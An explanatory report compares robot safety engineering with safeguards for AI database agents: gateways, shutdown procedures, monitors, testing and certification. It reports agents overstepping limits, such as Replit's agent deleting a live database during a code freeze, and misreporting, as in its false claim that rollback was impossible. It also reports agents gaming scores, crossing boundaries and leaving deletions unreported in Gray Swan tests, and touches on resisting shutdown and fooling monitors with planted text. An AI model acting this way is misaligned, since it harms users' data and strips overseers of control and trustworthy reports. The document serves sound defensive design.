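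A category 1 stop is a good model for agents. The gateway first refuses new tool calls. It gives the current transaction, say, five seconds to finish, and has the database undo it if it doesn't. Then it closes the open sessions, revokes the credentials and ends the process. If the agent seems to be leaking data, the gateway should skip the five seconds, because an untidy database is easier to repair than a leak.

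None of these steps should depend on the model. An agent that asks to finish its batch before stopping may be right, but operators can't tell that request from an attempt to avoid being stopped. If the gateway and database handle the cleanup, nobody has to decide which it is.

The restart rules carry over well. If the gateway pauses merges during a billing run, the agent can resume by itself afterwards. After an emergency halt, an employee should find the cause, reset the gateway and then start the agent as a separate step. Many companies run their software under a supervisor program that restarts anything that crashes, so if an administrator only ends the agent's process, it may be running again seconds later.

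The agent's notes can also be wrong after a restart. If it wrote "batch 101 done" just before the database undid that batch, it will skip 1,000 customers. Recording progress in the same transaction as the batch prevents this, because the database then keeps both or neither.

### The database deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted the live database. According to his posts at the time, the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

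The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit already had backups and one-click project restoration.

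The code freeze was only an instruction, whereas separate databases would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent decided. The mistaken answer about the rollback matters just as much when planning a stop, because a user who believed it might have started rebuilding the records by hand or overwritten the backup. Staff should rehearse a restore beforehand so that they don't have to ask the agent that caused the damage whether it works.

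### Undo for agents

Developers have since built more undo functions into agents. In September 2025, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, which let a user undo the agent's edits to files. Checkpoints don't undo the effects of commands the agent runs, so they wouldn't restore a database it had deleted from the command line.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses an older database technique for jobs too long or too scattered for one transaction. Each step has a compensating action, such as cancelling a hotel booking if the flight falls through. Compensating for a step is weaker than undoing it, since a refund returns the money but the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

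*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule for agents that repair faults in cloud services, which is that a repair must not leave the system worse than before. If a repair does, STRATUS undoes it and can try another. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. So undo can make an agent more useful as well as safer, because it lets the agent try things. But the method requires a way to detect that a change has made things worse, and a wrong merge, unlike a failing cloud service, usually doesn't set off alarms.

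Restoring a backup can also erase correct work. If the agent goes wrong at 4 p.m. and the company restores last night's copy, it loses a day of edits by its staff. Many databases can instead replay their log up to a chosen moment, but someone has to know when the errors began. If a customer reports a wrong merge weeks later, employees will probably have to repair that record by hand.

### Microsoft's draft code

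Some developers also want the model itself to cooperate with a stop. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a draft code of conduct that Microsoft published on 14 September 2026 for its in-house models. Under the draft, the models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Any sub-agents they delegate work to must have safety limits at least as strict as their own and must also honour shutdown instructions. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

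The clause on sub-agents is valuable, because an agent hasn't stopped if its helpers carry on. But the code describes how a model should behave, and a company needs a stop that works even when the model misbehaves. A robot's emergency stop doesn't depend on its navigation software. And even if the model shuts down when told to, the 100,000 customer records are still in the wrong table.

Allowing only authorised people to stop an agent differs from robot practice, where anyone nearby may press the red button, but it is sensible for agents. A stray press delays a warehouse by a few minutes, but if any text could halt an agent, a customer could type "stop" into a comments box and interrupt a migration at the worst moment.

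### Which actions need approval first

An action has a safe state if the company can restore the earlier condition before anyone relies on the new one. By that test, the database agent's actions divide as follows:

| Action | Safe to halt or undo? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Search records | Yes, if the results stay inside the company | None |
| Correct a phone number, keeping the old one | Yes, until someone uses the new number | None, within a set budget |
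| Merge two records, keeping both originals | Yes, until the next billing run | Before the billing run |
| Copy records to a new table | Yes, until the switch | Before the switch |
| Delete a record permanently | No | Before the deletion |
| Send a letter, a payment or data to an outsider | No | Before sending |

The deadlines in the middle rows are useful because they let an employee review a day's merges together in the afternoon instead of interrupting the agent for each one. They also show that the reversibility of a tool's actions can change over time. A merge that is easy to undo at noon may have disclosed someone's purchases by the next morning.

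Deletion can move up the table if the agent only hides records and the database erases them 30 days later. An employee then has a month to notice a mistake. But the company can't extend that period forever, because customers in the EU can often require it to erase their data without undue delay.

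## Keeping the safety function separate from the navigation software

A stop protects people only if something triggers it in time. On the pallet robot, a chain of scanner, safety controller and brakes triggers and carries out the stop, separately from the software that plans the route. The manufacturer has to show how reliable this chain is, but needs no comparable proof for the route planner, which may be sophisticated, buggy or partly learned from data. Without this division, nobody could certify a robot that chooses its own path.

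### One stop, from laser pulse to brakes

Suppose the robot is driving at 1.5 m/s when a worker steps into the aisle ahead. The scanner sweeps laser pulses across the area with a rotating mirror and times their reflections. A pulse that returns after 10 nanoseconds has hit something 1.5 m away. The scanner compares each distance with the protective field for the robot's current speed.

If something is inside the field on two successive scans, which take 0.08 s, the scanner switches off its safety outputs. These outputs are on while the field is clear, so a cut cable has the same effect as a detected leg. The safety controller then stops the motors and applies the brakes, which takes another 0.10 s. The robot has travelled 27 cm by then, and it needs another 1.13 m to stop.

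The planner has no part in the safety function, though it may use the same scanner. In Pilz's example, the scanner also sends its measurements to the Robot Operating System, an open-source software package that uses them to draw maps and avoid obstacles. Sharing the scanner is harmless as long as the planner can only read its data.

The planner also must not choose the field. According to SICK, sensors that measure the vehicle's speed can select it. If the planner chose it, a bug might leave the robot driving at 1.5 m/s with the 25 cm field meant for 0.3 m/s. The robot would travel 27 cm before its brakes engaged, so it would hit the worker at full speed.

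The separation isn't perfect, because the planner still steers. TÜV Rheinland points out that the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 sets no performance level for steering, and a sudden swerve can put someone who was safely beside the robot directly in front of it. The planner also affects how often the robot needs its safety chain, since a planner that heads straight for people will trigger the scanner far more often than one that gives them plenty of room.

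### Performance levels

A dangerous failure is one that leaves a safety function unable to act when someone needs it. A fault that stops the robot for no reason is a nuisance, but not dangerous in this sense. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by their rate of dangerous failures per hour, and ISO 3691-4 sets the minimum grade for each function:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one, running nonstop | Examples from ISO 3691-4 |
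|---|---|---|---|
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | Parking brake, load handling |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | Overspeed detection |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,142 years | Braking, personnel detection, emergency stop |

The risk graph explains why the important functions need level d. Level c is enough for overspeed detection, presumably because a failure there can hurt someone only if the robot also drives too fast.

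Testing a scanner for 1,142 years is impractical, so engineers calculate its dangerous failure rate from the failure rates of its parts and the way they are connected. If a single channel, meaning one complete path from input to output, fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, its rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only level c.

Designers usually reach level d by adding a second channel, so that either channel can stop the robot by itself. But if one channel fails and nobody notices, the robot may drive for years with only the other. The controller therefore has to test itself, for example by comparing the two channels and stopping the robot if they disagree.

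Both channels can also fail from the same cause, such as a voltage surge or overheating. If one dangerous failure in ten affects both, the pair still fails at 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, however good the self-tests are, so the second channel makes the system only ten times as reliable. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires measures against common causes, such as routing the cables separately or using different technologies in the two channels.

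### Adding up the chain

The stop fails if any one of the three parts fails, so engineers add their rates. These figures are illustrative:

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Safety controller | 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Brakes and their control | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Whole chain** | **4.9 × 10⁻⁷** |

The chain reaches level d. In a fleet of 100 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, one robot's chain would fail dangerously about once every five years. The failure could cause an accident only if someone were in the way before anyone discovered the fault.

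A chain of three parts that each meet level d may not meet level d itself. With brakes rated at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still level d, the total rises to 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ and the chain drops to level c. Even a perfect scanner would remove only 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ from that total.

According to SICK, a safety function that includes a laser scanner of this type can reach level d at most, even though the scanner's failure rate would be good enough for level e. The failure rate covers only random hardware faults, while the device type also reflects how well the scanner detects things in difficult conditions. At the docking station, the risk graph gives level e if people often stand between the robot and the frame. A laser scanner alone can't provide that level, so the site's planners have to keep people out of the gap or eliminate the gap.

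The calculation doesn't cover human errors either, such as a protective field that an engineer has set too short.

### Machine learning outside the safety chain

Using machine learning in the planner doesn't change much, as long as the planner stays outside the safety chain. ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Safety of Machinery — Relationship with ISO 12100* (2024), considers a driverless vehicle that learns to optimise its routes and speed. It lists the new risks that could result, including higher speeds, sudden changes of direction, and driving where people have too little clearance. The remedies are familiar: a speed limit, sensors that detect people, and a detection field that changes with the vehicle's speed and position.

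Another example in the report is a laser cutter that learns to remove finished parts from a metal sheet, using 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups. If a part gets stuck, the machine tries different ways to remove it until one works. The learning creates no new hazard because guards keep people away from the cutting table whatever the machine does.

ISO/TR 22100-5 concludes that the ordinary method of ISO 12100 can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery, but the report covers only AI that works within preset limits and excludes AI in safety-related sensors and controls. Within that scope, the conclusion is reasonable, because nobody has to know what the planner has learned if the safety chain limits what the planner can do.

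### Machine learning inside the safety chain

The harder case is a learned model that itself decides when to stop. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India also adopted, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function. The examples for the pallet robot are added here:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
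|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, can make its decisions | A neural network detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, makes no decisions | A network warns that the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | An AI tool helps to write the controller's software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A learned planner affects how often the scanner has to stop the robot |
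| D | Separated so that it can't affect the safety function | A program forecasts next week's orders |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards, and Class II with those standards plus additional methods. When the report appeared, nobody knew of a set of methods sufficient for Class III. Class III technology may be used only at level D, which is also the only level where a system may keep learning while in use.

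Under this scheme, a large language model that decides whether an action is safe would probably be at level A1 and in Class III, a combination for which TR 5469 has no solution. The same model would be much easier to accept at level C or D, with conventional software guarding it. TR 5469 mentions redesigning a system this way when developers can't test an AI component reliably.

TR 5469 only gives information. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the successor is being written because existing standards don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, although industry is starting to use it in autonomous mobile robots and other applications. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice for Part 1, covers both AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial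 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

European law will also treat safety functions and navigation software differently. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), most machinery makers can still assess their own products, but six categories need an outside assessment. According to a summary by the European Parliament, one of the six is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. As with the draft of ISO 3691-4, it's debatable whether this includes a network that stays fixed after training. Robot makers have a good commercial reason to keep machine learning out of the safety chain, because doing so avoids the question.

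### A camera system that recognises people

Machine learning inside the chain has advantages. A laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a box, so it slows the robot for both. Bricher and Müller tested four neural networks that detect people or individual body parts in depth camera images. In their test, a robot arm tightened screws on an engine block while a person worked nearby, and it slowed down only when that person came too close.

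The job took 22.8 seconds with the best network, 27.0 with a laser scanner and 35.1 at a constant slow speed. But in the worst case, the networks needed between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds to detect a person and slow the robot, enough time for someone walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 0.5 to 1.3 m. One of the methods also failed to detect people in certain poses.

A calculation of random failures doesn't cover missed poses, because the network may miss a person every time they adopt one of those poses. If a worker adopts such a pose once in an eight-hour shift, that makes 0.125 missed detections an hour, or 125,000 times the upper limit for level d. Sending the result through a certified safety controller, as the test system did, doesn't help if the network has failed to detect the person.

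The experiment had one test subject and one task, and Bricher and Müller describe it as a feasibility study, not a certified system. It does illustrate a trade-off between safety and speed. A manufacturer could keep the scanner in charge and let the camera only slow the robot further. Missing a person would then leave the robot no less safe than before, but the robot wouldn't be any faster. It saves time only if the network is allowed to keep the speed up when the scanner would have reduced it.

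### A gateway for the database agent

For the database agent, the action gateway and the database's own permissions together play the role of the safety chain. Suppose the agent asks to merge records 48,112 and 90,377 and explains that they clearly belong to the same person. The gateway checks that the request names exactly two records and that no billing run is under way. It then looks up both tax numbers and refuses the merge if they differ, however convincing the agent's explanation is.

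The gateway has to look up the tax numbers itself, for the same reason that the robot's planner mustn't choose the protective field. If the agent supplied them in its request, it could make any two records match. The tests in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* include a borderline case. The researchers added a customer ID field to an airline agent's tool for cancelling tickets, and a rule compares that ID with the ticket owner's. The agent fills in the field, so a manipulated agent could enter the owner's ID while acting for someone else. Taking the ID from the customer's login would close this gap.

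The gateway must also be the only way in. If the agent has its own database password, it can bypass the gateway, perhaps without any bad intention, because a direct connection works when the gateway blocks a call. Only the gateway should hold the password, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the gateway's rules. If the gateway crashes, no calls should get through, just as a cut cable stops the robot.

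Software has one advantage here, which is that a gateway can let the agent go right up to a limit and refuse the call that would cross it. A robot can't stop instantly, so its safety chain has to act 1.4 m before the boundary.

### How many requirements fit into fixed rules

The main doubt about gateways is whether fixed rules can express enough of what matters. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, which calls such rules "symbolic guardrails", starts with a review of 80 benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) for agent safety and security. In 49, the agent received no safety rules. Another 19 set only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven stated rules precise enough for someone to check whether an agent had followed them.

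The team then looked closely at three kinds of agent: one that handles airline bookings, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. The first two came with written policies. The medical benchmark had none, so the researchers generated one with language models, partly through an automated form of STPA. They sorted the requirements by hand into those that a fixed rule could enforce and those that it couldn't:

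| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| **Total** | **126** | **93** | **74%** |

Most of the rules were simple. Before the agent cancels a flight, one rule checks that it hasn't departed. Others make the agent's software ask the user for confirmation, or show a prepared message instead of letting the model write one. Only five of the 93 required something more complex, such as enforcing the order of calls or tracking where data has been.

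The 74% figure is encouraging, but it gives every requirement equal weight, and the remaining quarter could include those that would be most dangerous to violate. The figure also comes from three agents with narrow jobs. The medical assistant, whose mistakes could do the most harm, has the lowest share. Its policy is also the least realistic of the three, since no hospital wrote it.

### Safety and usefulness in the tests

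Next, the team ran the agents with and without the rules being enforced. The agents had the full policy in their instructions both times, so the comparison shows what enforcement adds to telling a model the rules.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, rules not enforced | Tasks completed, rules not enforced | Tasks completed, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
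| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent into breaking a rule, the violation rate rose to 62%. It reached 78% when the agent had two general-purpose tools for sending requests instead of eight specific ones.

With the rules in force, violations fell to zero in every test, because the software refuses any call that breaks a rule and the researchers counted only violations of those rules. The agents could still have done harm that the rules didn't cover. In the medical test, the researchers enforced only 23 of the 34 possible rules. Ten of the others needed medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

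The violation rates without enforcement may be somewhat too high. The team counted a task as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply information that a check needed, even if the action would have done no harm. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also well behind today's models, and the difference between the two suggests that newer models break fewer rules. But an agent that made one forbidden merge in 1,000 would still make ten in 10,000, and a gateway can prevent all of them with little overhead.

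The agents also completed more tasks with the rules in force, which is more surprising because people often expect safeguards to get in an agent's way. The gains in the airline tests, though, were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the improvement to refused calls coming back with a reason, which lets the agent try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. This is plausible, and it suggests writing helpful error messages. An agent that gets "Refused: tax numbers differ" has a reason to leave those two records alone, while one that gets only "error" may just try again.

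### Requirements that need judgment

The team couldn't turn four kinds of requirements into rules: those about the agent's tone, those that forbade it to make things up, those that told it to conduct a conversation in a certain order, and those that depended on common sense. For example, one requirement barred the agent from offering a customer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", and a program can't reliably tell what counts as asking.

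Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that a program can check. The researchers suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is enforceable, but it also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

The gateway's tax-number rule is a substitute of this kind. When a number is missing, the rule leaves the decision to employees, and it will allow a wrong merge if a clerk once entered a husband's tax number in his wife's record.

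### Monitors that are language models

A second language model could read the records and check whether they describe the same person. Developers already use such monitors widely, and the monitors can handle all four kinds of requirement that rules can't. But Doshi and colleagues argue that such monitors only make failures less likely, which isn't enough against a persistent attacker.

A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent, and a test can fail to reveal this. Suppose the company tests its monitor on 1,000 wrong merges that its engineers invented, and the monitor catches 990. The agent's real mistakes are harder to catch, because they involve records that one language model has already misjudged. If the monitor misses half of them, its miss rate is fifty times what the test suggested. Only the catch rate on the agent's real mistakes is useful, and an employee has to find those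 mistakes without relying on the monitor.

A sentence planted in a comments box can also make both models fail if both read it, so the monitor should see as little outside text as possible.

For redundant AI components, TR 5469 recommends diversity, for example in the development teams, training data, hardware and sensors. Buying the monitor from a different company provides some of this, but large language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap. Giving the monitor different evidence, the equivalent of a different sensor, looks more promising because the two models are then less likely to make the same mistake, even if they come from the same developer. If the agent compares names and birth dates, the monitor could compare payment histories or signatures.

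Language models can also help write the rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* counts this among the methods that can't give guarantees, since the model may write a bad rule. That seems too strict, because if an employee reviews the rule once and nobody changes it afterwards, the gateway will apply it as reliably as any other rule. This use of AI is close to level B in TR 5469, where AI contributes only to development.

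A monitor is safest when it can only add caution. It may refuse a merge or send it to an employee, but it must never approve one that the gateway has refused. Under this rule, the monitor's mistakes only take up time. If it raises a false alarm on 2% of 10,000 merges, employees review 200 cases, which takes a little over three hours at a minute each. TR 5469 places AI that further reduces risk at level C, provided that the risk is acceptable even if the AI fails.

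### What an assessor could certify separately

An assessor could examine the gateway much like the robot's safety controller. It is a small, conventional program, so existing methods for safety software apply to it, and the assessor doesn't need to know which model the agent uses. What the assessor could confirm is narrower than what the company wants:

| What the company wants | What a fixed rule can guarantee | What remains a matter of judgment |
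|---|---|---|
| No deletion of customers who owe money | No deletion while the database shows an unpaid balance | Whether the balance is correct |
| No merging of different people | No merge unless the tax numbers match | Whether the records describe one person |
| No private data in emails to strangers | The agent can't send email | Whether an employee should approve a draft |
| No obedience to planted instructions | The agent can't read the comments | Whether a sentence in a letter is an instruction |

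A performance level would be of little use for the gateway. The company could run the gateway on two servers and calculate a very low failure rate, but hardware faults matter much less than a rule that allows the wrong merge every time.

The robot's scanner also relies on a crude rule, which is to treat anything in its field as a person. The rule works because its errors are mostly on the safe side, and an unnecessary stop for a box takes only a few seconds. The gateway can err on the safe side too, but this takes more time. If half of 10,000 suspected duplicates lack a tax number, employees have to decide 5,000 cases themselves, which takes 83 hours at a minute each.

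TR 5469 describes a related problem in which a tightly limited AI component may end up merely imitating the limiter. If the agent may merge only records with matching tax numbers, a ten-line script could find those pairs without AI. The company presumably wanted an agent for the other 5,000, where someone has to weigh a misspelt name against an old address. In the tests, the agents could still be useful because the rules limited the task without determining the answer. For the difficult merges, the company must either pay employees to decide or trust the model's judgment, and certifying the gateway doesn't show how good that judgment is.

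## Validation testing: what a passed test shows

A gateway can hold an agent to fixed rules, but the company still needs to know how well the agent decides within them. Testing is the obvious way to find out. Robot makers can convince an assessor with a few dozen trials, but most of the reasons so few are enough don't apply to a language model.

### Testing the pallet robot

Clause 5 of ISO 3691-4 contains the tests, which cover stability, the detection of people and "fitness for purpose", meaning the truck's structure and its behaviour in motion. They take up about four pages in the final draft of the 2023 edition, compared with 26 for Annex E, a binding list for verifying all of the standard's safety requirements. Many requirements need no test drive. For example, an assessor can check a warning sign by looking at it.

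The detection tests for driverless trucks usually use two cylinders in place of people. One, 70 mm across and 400 mm tall, stands upright in the robot's path like a lower leg. The other, 200 mm across and 600 mm long, lies across the path like someone who has fallen. A scanner mounted 25 cm above the floor would detect the upright cylinder, but its beam would pass over the one lying down.

The assessor also has to place the test piece at both edges of the path, because a protective field that is too narrow can pass a test done only in the middle. For the pallet robot, two cylinders, three positions, two speeds and two directions of travel make 24 cases. Three stops per case make 72 stops, which take about two and a half hours at two minutes each.

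The robot passes if it stops before touching the cylinder, but the size of the remaining gap tells an assessor more than the pass does. At 1.5 m/s, the pallet robot has a field of 1.66 m and should need 1.395 m to stop, which leaves about 26 cm. If it stops only 10 cm from the cylinder, it has passed, but its brakes are about 13% weaker than the designer assumed. An assessor who measures the gap can find that fault before it causes a collision.

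Technicians test the stability of many trucks on a tilting platform. Tilting can substitute for braking because part of the load's weight then pulls it sideways. Braking at 1 m/s² has the same effect on a load as a tilt of 5.8 degrees. The tall stack of boxes that starts to tip under braking at 1.6 m/s² would also tip on a platform at a little over 9 degrees, where a technician can catch it.

Other tests take place in a laboratory. Applus+ Laboratories measures electromagnetic interference, tests electrical safety, and reviews the control software and technical file. It says it has no specific accreditation for the 2023 edition and relies on equivalent older standards, so a buyer should ask which standard a laboratory's accreditation covers.

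ISO 3691-4 also has a section on commissioning, when the robot enters service at the customer's site. A robot that passed every test at the factory can fail there. If a wet patch halves the braking force and nobody has lengthened the scanner's protective field, the pallet robot is still moving at 0.93 m/s when it reaches the test cylinder. The site's engineers therefore need to repeat the stopping test on the worst piece of floor, and test the robot in the places where it switches fields or mutes its scanner.

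### Why a few trials can be enough

Engineers can use so few trials because they know which cases are hardest. The pallet robot needs the most room to stop when it is fully loaded and at top speed, and its scanner is worst at detecting dark material, which reflects little light. If the robot stops for a black cylinder at that load and speed, it will almost certainly stop for a pale one at half the speed.

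Results between the tested cases are also predictable. The pallet robot needs 1.23 m to stop from 1.4 m/s and 1.395 m from 1.5 m/s, and its stopping distance from 1.45 m/s falls between the two. Finally, the brakes work the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them.

A good test plan includes cases where full speed or full load isn't the worst case. Suppose the scanner is meant to use a 0.65 m field at speeds up to 0.8 m/s, but an engineer has set the switch at 1.0 m/s by mistake. At just under 1.0 m/s, the robot needs 0.68 m to stop, so it hits the cylinder, although it passes at full speed. The assessor therefore has to test just below every switching point as well as at maximum speed. Similarly, a light but tall load tips more easily than a heavy, flat one.

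An assessor can test the database agent's gateway in much the same way. A merge request either names exactly two records or doesn't, a billing run is either under way or not, and the tax numbers can match, differ or be missing. That makes 12 combinations, only one of which should get through. Because the rules are fixed, trying each combination once is a good start. The assessor can then try awkward cases, such as two requests at the same moment or a tax number typed with a space. The assessor should also shut the gateway down and check that no tool call gets past it, just as a robot's assessor unplugs the scanner to check that the robot stops.

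By contrast, nobody can name the customer record that the language model behind the gateway will handle worst, and a good decision about "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" doesn't guarantee a good one about "Jon Smyth". The tester therefore has to rely on the number of trials.

### No failures in *n* trials

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without a failure is

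(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of passing all *n* runs falls to 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For an agent that passes all of 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.3%, which means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

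By the same statistics, ten successful stops are weak evidence about the robot. With nothing else known about the machine, the upper bound on its probability of failing to stop is still 26%. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the limit for performance level d, takes about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 342 years of nonstop running for a single robot. A hundred robots could do it in about three and a half years, but one dangerous failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

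Manufacturers instead reach the figure by using redundant channels and calculating the failure rate from component data. Some of that data comes from testing, because small parts are easy to test in bulk. A relay that switches once a second completes a million cycles in under 12 days, and a manufacturer can test a hundred at once. A language model has no comparable parts whose failure rates an engineer could measure separately and combine.

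But software has the advantage that a company can run a thousand copies of an agent in parallel, so millions of trials are at least conceivable. Judging the results is the difficult part. To show that the database agent gets fewer than one merge in 10,000 wrong, the company needs 30,000 correct merges in a row. At one minute per merge, an employee would need 500 hours to check them.

### AIUC-1

The closest thing agents have to a certification standard is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private American firm. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes that month's text of the standard. It has 51 requirements in six domains:

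| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data, prevent leaks of personal data |
| Security | 10 | Detect malicious inputs, prevent unauthorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Test before deployment, prevent harmful or out-of-scope outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers, restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures, keep logs, check suppliers |
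| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement comes with controls, some mandatory and some supplemental. For unsafe tool calls, the main controls are to restrict the agent to approved functions, check the inputs of each call, enforce rate limits and transaction caps, and log everything. These closely match the database agent's gateway. But the text gives no figure for the rate limit, whereas Annex A of ISO 3691-4 sets a speed limit of 0.3 m/s for a robot with muted detection.

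Several safeguards that seem basic are optional. A company can choose whether to include the requirements that users be able to pause, stop or redirect the agent and that high-risk outputs be flagged for human review. Human approval of sensitive tool calls is a supplemental control. A truck manufacturer, by contrast, must include an emergency stop. Optional requirements make sense for a standard that covers everything from voice assistants to accounting software, but they mean that two certified agents may have quite different protections.

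Six of the requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. One covers attacks, including planted instructions, attempts to get the model to break its rules, and simulated malicious tool calls. The others cover harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, made-up answers, tool calls, and other risks the customer defines. To test the database agent's tool calls, for example, the assessor would try to get it to merge forbidden records or read payment details. For the two requirements on society, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results.

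### Who tests, and who has passed

External auditors check a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first authorised auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same kind of audit, and Sensiba, another American firm, has provisional accreditation. Schellman says that the whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks and that AIUC's own team helps applicants find gaps in their controls at the start. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate is valid for 12 months if the quarterly tests continue.

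AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants prepare, tests them and certifies them. For machinery, a committee writes the standard, most manufacturers may test their own machines against it, and any third-party certificate comes from an independent test house. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". Its link to insurance may help, since an insurer that passes bad agents has to pay for their mistakes. Whether this outweighs its incentive to sell certificates depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself would bear.

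Companies have been quick to sign up. Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin, was among the first to get the certificate. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that Fieldguide, whose agents help with audits, followed in May 2026 and the accounting platform BlackLine in November. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint certification with AIUC in October.

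### What 5,000 simulations would show

The standard's requirements and controls do not set a number of test runs or a pass mark. AgentCertified, an anonymous website, reports that AIUC puts each agent through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations before insuring it. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an online wiki, quotes the software company UiPath as saying that its own certification covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios. The larger figure is more favourable, so using it gives a fair test of how much such a programme could show.

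If an agent passed all 5,000, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.06% per run. At 100,000 runs a day, that still allows 60 failures a day. Even this result depends on several assumptions:

| Situation | Upper bound | Failures per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 independent runs, all passed | 0.06% | 60 |
| 2,000 independent runs, all passed | 0.15% | 150 |
| 5,000 runs, but the grader misses half of all failures | 0.12% | 120 |
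| 5,000 runs, with 10 failures | 0.34% | 340 |
| 5,000 runs that are really variants of 100 attacks | 3% | 3,000 |

The last row assumes the worst case, in which an agent that resists one version of an attack always resists the others. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but generating thousands of variants is so easy that a large number of simulations is not strong evidence by itself. A buyer would learn more from how many distinct attacks were tested and how many succeeded.

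The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's real work. Simulated attacks are in one respect harder than ordinary work, so the agent may do better in practice. But the database agent's most likely mistake is to merge the records of two people who share a name and a birth date. This mistake involves no attacker, so the agent could pass every simulated attack and still make it every time.

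### How often agents cheat

Some tests do cover ordinary work. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

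In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The database agent could do much the same if an employee told it to reduce the number of duplicates to zero, because deleting records is quicker than working out which ones belong together.

The models differed enormously:

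| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

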